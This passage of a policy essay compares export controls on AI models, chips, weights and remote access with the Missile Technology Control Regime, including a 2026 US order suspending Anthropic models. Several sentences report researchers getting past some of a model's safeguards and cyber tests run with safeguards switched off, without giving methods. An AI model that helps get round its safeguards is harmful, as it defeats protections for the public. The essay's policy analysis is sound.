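A government could instead control what the model produces. American law already restricts technical information about weapons and many dual-use goods, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on American arms-export rules. The researchers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. In at least one category, every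 model produced information that would probably need an export licence. The researchers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct.

If access were the controlled item, the exporter would probably be the company that runs the model, because it decides who may use the model and which safeguards to install. The company could not simply rely on the public-domain exemption, because a model may combine scattered public facts into guidance that no one has published, and answering one user does not publish the answer.

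The practical difficulty is deciding which answers need a licence. A specialist may need hours to classify a piece of technical information, and the result can depend on the user's nationality and location, which the user can falsify. The company would have to make these decisions in seconds, for millions of conversations. Blocking whole subjects instead would make the model far less useful for legitimate work, because export rules cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing. Just Security therefore recommends concentrating on the most sensitive fields and considering whether foreign models offer the same information.

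Remote access has one advantage over missiles and weights, because the supplier can withdraw it after the sale. A company that finds a customer misusing a hosted model can close the account, and it can keep a record of every query. A regime for remote access could set rules for screening customers and sharing information about abuse, which would resemble bank supervision more than a list of forbidden exports.

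### Whether suppliers can withhold AI

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that AI has anything suitable to control. They describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, and argue that such a cartel works only if outsiders can't get the controlled material elsewhere. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. Chips are the closest, but they think Chinese companies could eventually catch up. If open models slightly behind the best are good enough for business, crime and most military work, fewer buyers will need the chips that a regime withholds.

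They add that a somewhat better AI model gives its owner a somewhat greater strategic advantage, whereas even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Any threshold for AI would therefore be more arbitrary than the line between having a bomb and not having one.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument against nuclear models of governance applies less strongly to the MTCR, because missiles, like AI, have no equivalent of plutonium. Speier argued that suppliers could slow a missile programme by withholding enough of its many parts, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time. Their point about open models is harder to answer. If the danger comes from a novice with a model that anyone can download, withholding the best chips from foreign governments does not address it.

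Justin Sherman objects in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In the early 1990s, for example, the United States required licences to export strong encryption software, but the program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. The MTCR also controls software and technical knowledge, but a country that obtains missile blueprints still needs a factory, materials and years of testing, whereas someone who obtains model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

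Sherman's objection therefore applies much more to weights and access than to chips. Unpublished weights may still be controllable, because a developer can keep them on a small number of secure servers. For these weights, computer security matters at least as much as export licensing, because licensing does not prevent theft.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious one, though its value as a chokepoint depends on the scale of use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 25 of them to hold a 2-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Those 25 chips have about 3% of the computing power at which the November rule requires a licence. Chip controls could make it hard to run thousands of copies of a published model, or to train a much better successor, but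 they would not stop a modest organisation from running one copy.

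## Whether suppliers would agree and keep refusing

Export controls delay a buyer only while every important supplier keeps refusing to sell. The MTCR's members have tried to maintain that refusal since 1987, with more success against ballistic missiles than against cruise missiles and drones.

### What the MTCR achieved

The MTCR had effectively slowed the spread of long-range ballistic missiles by its thirtieth anniversary, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017). Alberque and Wright say the regime helped to slow or stop programmes including the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. They add that diplomatic and economic pressure also played a part.

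It is hard to measure how much of the credit the regime deserves. Tom Karako, who wrote the critical CSIS paper, thinks the presumption of denial did "tremendous good" against Scud-like programmes in countries such as Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. But in Iraq, UN inspectors dismantled the missile programme after the 1991 Gulf War. South Korea accepted limits on its missiles in separate agreements with the United States, starting with a maximum range of 180 km in 1979. The two governments gradually relaxed the limits and abolished them in 2021. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, two former National Security Council officials, point out in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that South Korea and Taiwan both had ballistic missile programmes in 1987 and went on to build sophisticated missiles regardless of the MTCR.

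The evidence suggests that refusals made missile programmes slower and more expensive, which gave governments time to press for their cancellation. Alberque and Wright believe that a state willing to accept the delay and expense will probably get its missiles eventually, unless MTCR members also use other incentives or penalties.

Even this much depended on the conditions of the time. Karako explains that the United States and its allies dominated the technology and the market, and that they could concentrate on one problem, the spread of Scuds to Soviet client states. The missiles were also closely connected to nuclear weapons.

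Cruise missiles spread much further. Alberque and Wright count three states with them in 1987 (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union), and 23 states and one nonstate actor in 2021. It is unclear from these figures how many states would have had cruise missiles without the MTCR, and the MTCR does not stop members from building their own. But the increase is too large to count as containment. Many more countries can now make small turbofan engines and precision guidance systems, so a foreign supplier's refusal matters less to them.

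Suppliers outside the regime also kept selling. Ford's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) blamed the worst missile proliferation on North Korea, Iran and Chinese entities. Ford was a State Department official at the time and had reason to stress the failings of outsiders, but Karako also describes Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, supplying missiles and drones to Russia.

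### How the presumption of denial weakened

The presumption of denial was hardest to maintain for drones. A large drone can meet the Category I definition even if it is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon, and armies increasingly wanted such drones for ordinary military work. Karako argues that American refusals to export them encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea, Israel and China. Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and he blames MTCR restrictions for the absence of American ones. Turkey and South Korea are MTCR members, so some of the competition came from inside the regime.

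In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones slower than 800 km per hour as Category II items and keep cruise missiles in Category I. Members and their technical experts discussed the proposal at nine meetings over more than two years but never reached the consensus it required. In July 2020 the United States adopted the change for its own exports only.

President Biden went further in January 2025 with a memorandum that let officials approve exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers case by case to partners with strong export controls, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). The memorandum excluded complete production facilities and kept a general policy against helping states outside the MTCR to acquire Category I military missiles. On 15 September 2025 the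 Trump administration announced that it would review exports of certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft, which removed them from the presumption of denial.

Supporters see these changes as overdue. Ford argued that the presumption had always been rebuttable, like the presumption of innocence, and that governments had mistaken it for a ban. He said that by refusing to sell slow drones, members were leaving the market to the suppliers who cared least about proliferation. Vaddi and Craft defend the 2025 memorandum by arguing that allies with good conventional missiles have less reason to seek nuclear weapons, and that American strictness had helped push South Korea towards Russia for space-launch technology. Karako considers all three changes too small and wants a presumption of approval for close allies.

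Before the 2025 changes, Alberque and Wright wrote that waivers and unilateral reinterpretations were probably the start of a broader move away from the presumption of denial.

Later events fit that prediction. One can defend the 2020 policy as correcting an outdated technical line. The January 2025 memorandum is harder to defend that way, because it covers the missiles and launchers that the founders set out to control and makes the decision depend more on who is buying. The United States acted alone both times, and the other members could not prevent it because the Guidelines leave export decisions to each government.

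An AI regime could reach this point much sooner. In January 2026, Washington dropped its presumption of denial for some chips going to China, little more than three years after the first controls. Ford concluded more generally that rules built on fixed technical parameters become outdated as technology advances. A threshold in training compute has the same weakness as the drone rule. Ford said the State Department preferred to define irresponsible behaviour in cyberspace by its effects.

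### A regime with or without China

The United States and its allies could agree on the rules of an AI regime more easily without China, but Chinese developers could go on publishing models that anyone may download. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to models from many companies, is only one part of the market, but its figures show that many customers already find the Chinese models good enough.

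The regime would still have something to withhold, because the best closed models are better at hacking than Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model released in July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests that compared them. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

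The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows the models' maximum ability, not what an ordinary customer could do with them. But maximum ability is what matters when deciding whether to export weights. On these results, suppliers outside China could have denied buyers a real advantage in the summer of 2026, until Chinese developers caught up, but not the ability to attack a poorly defended network, which Kimi K3 already had.

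China's relationship with the MTCR suggests a compromise. China has never joined, but it declared that it would follow the rules, and in 1994 it accepted the American interpretation of the range and payload threshold. Washington could then challenge particular sales by citing a shared rule, and China had no veto over the Annex. The arrangement did not end the sales, and in 2020 Ford still described Chinese entities as the major source of missile-related equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan.

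Full membership would have given China a veto, and Russia's record as a member shows why that would be dangerous. According to Vaddi and Craft, Russia blocked new multilateral controls on dual-use technologies, which prevented governments from agreeing on how to regulate quantum computing and AI. It also got around the MTCR Guidelines to obtain Iranian drones. Even a friendly member can use the consensus rule for unrelated purposes, as Italy did when it held up India's application to join the MTCR because India had arrested two Italian servicemen.

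Dodge and Hochberg reject any AI arms control agreement with China. They expect Beijing to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and they think China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also don't believe that anyone could verify compliance. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, so an inspector couldn't tell how a country uses its models by checking which ones it has.

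Verification is a weaker objection to a supplier regime, which does not have to count what its members possess, but cheating would still be a serious problem. Other governments can sometimes trace a smuggled chip, but a Chinese company could send unpublished weights to a customer without anyone outside noticing. A promise to stop publishing weights above some level of capability would be easier to police, because a government could not hide a breach.

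Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny chips, cloud access, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to press its allies to do the same. They estimate that the West's advantage in these inputs has a "half-life" of five to ten years, though they say an AI model largely wrote the section containing that estimate. Their examples of evasion, including a scheme in which three men in Singapore allegedly misled server makers about where restricted chips were going, also count against their own policy. So they argue mainly against including China, and their argument leaves room for an allied regime with better enforcement.

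China might accept narrower commitments if they also protected China. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts think Beijing could restrict its open models if, for example, someone used them to attack Chinese interests. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* presents talks on AI governance as a way out of the two countries' rival controls. For now those controls cover different things, since China's draft rules exempt the remote access that Washington restricted in June 2026.

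### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

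The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. It also noted three BIS advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

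The government relaxed the order in stages:

- On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the approval covered a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.
- On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait for further talks about Mythos 5.

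DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls.

The order may have withheld very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers obtained one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could produce the same one, including China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. It also tested only the reported technique, and Mythos 5 could do far more. But if the finding is right, a foreign attacker could have got the same help from a Chinese supplier throughout the 18 days.

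Allies at first received no special treatment, and they had no published criteria for judging the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was necessary (S&P Global 2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Before the crisis, agreed guidelines could have settled which capabilities required a licence, who would test a reported weakness, and which foreign hospitals, banks or power companies could keep their access in the meantime. Developers would then have had a reason to build the customer checks that Anthropic lacked. Allies would also have had an established channel for asking Washington for an explanation.

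But guidelines copied from the MTCR would not have guaranteed access. The MTCR's guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members, and the exporting government makes the final decision. The duty to consult after another member's refusal might even have made things harder for the allies, by delaying a European developer that wanted to offer a replacement.

Allies who want assured supply need a separate promise of access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, and Rasser proposes an American review agency whose decisions allies could recognise and reciprocate. Leaders at the G7 summit that June discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026) reports no binding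 outcome in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition at the G7*.

### Users who go elsewhere

Refusing a customer may send that customer to a less careful supplier, as happened with drones. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this in the reactions to the June order. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls".

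These examples show that competitors saw a marketing opportunity, but not that the order created the competition. Large models take a long time to train, and the Chinese share on OpenRouter had been rising since late 2024. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues more cautiously that countries facing a possible American cut-off may choose Chinese AI instead.

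This argument has an older precedent in satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Most countries would find it harder to build a rival to the best AI models, because the cost of training them rises two- to threefold or more each year. Downloading an open model is much quicker, although a country that relies on Chinese releases still depends on Beijing for the next one.

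In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects restrictions to move users from auditable services to private hardware, offshore providers and smuggled chips. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their employers had banned. The survey is weaker evidence, because an employee can ignore an office rule far more easily than a country can replace its AI supplier.

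His argument is about restriction without a supervised alternative, so a regime could reasonably respond by offering one. Members could refuse to export the weights of a dangerous model but provide monitored access to it, at a subsidised price for poorer countries. Users with legitimate needs would then have less reason to switch suppliers. Those who wanted to avoid supervision would still switch, but they would have to use a weaker model for a time.

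### Buyers who had no say

States outside the MTCR have called it a cartel. Its members restrict what others can buy while they develop their own missiles and trade with one another, and Alberque and Wright accept that this makes the regime discriminatory. An AI regime would give more people reason to complain. Few civilians need a rocket that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, whereas hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it. Gomes adds that most countries cannot train frontier models, so a restriction on open weights would remove one of the few ways they can get AI they control.

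A supplier regime can work without its buyers' consent. The MTCR's rules have also gained some acceptance over time. Several non-members follow the Guidelines voluntarily, and UN Security Council resolutions have based stricter controls on the Annex. But buyers who think the rules are unfair have less reason to help enforce them, for instance by stopping chips from being resold. Alberque and Wright suggest that missile suppliers should share the benefits of space launches with poorer states. For AI, supervised access could serve the same purpose.

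The best reply to all these objections is that even a temporary refusal can be worthwhile. But defenders can use the delay only if the regime keeps supplying them while it refuses others. Under the June order, even the American defenders in Project Glasswing had no access to Mythos 5 until 26 June, though they could still use Anthropic's earlier models.
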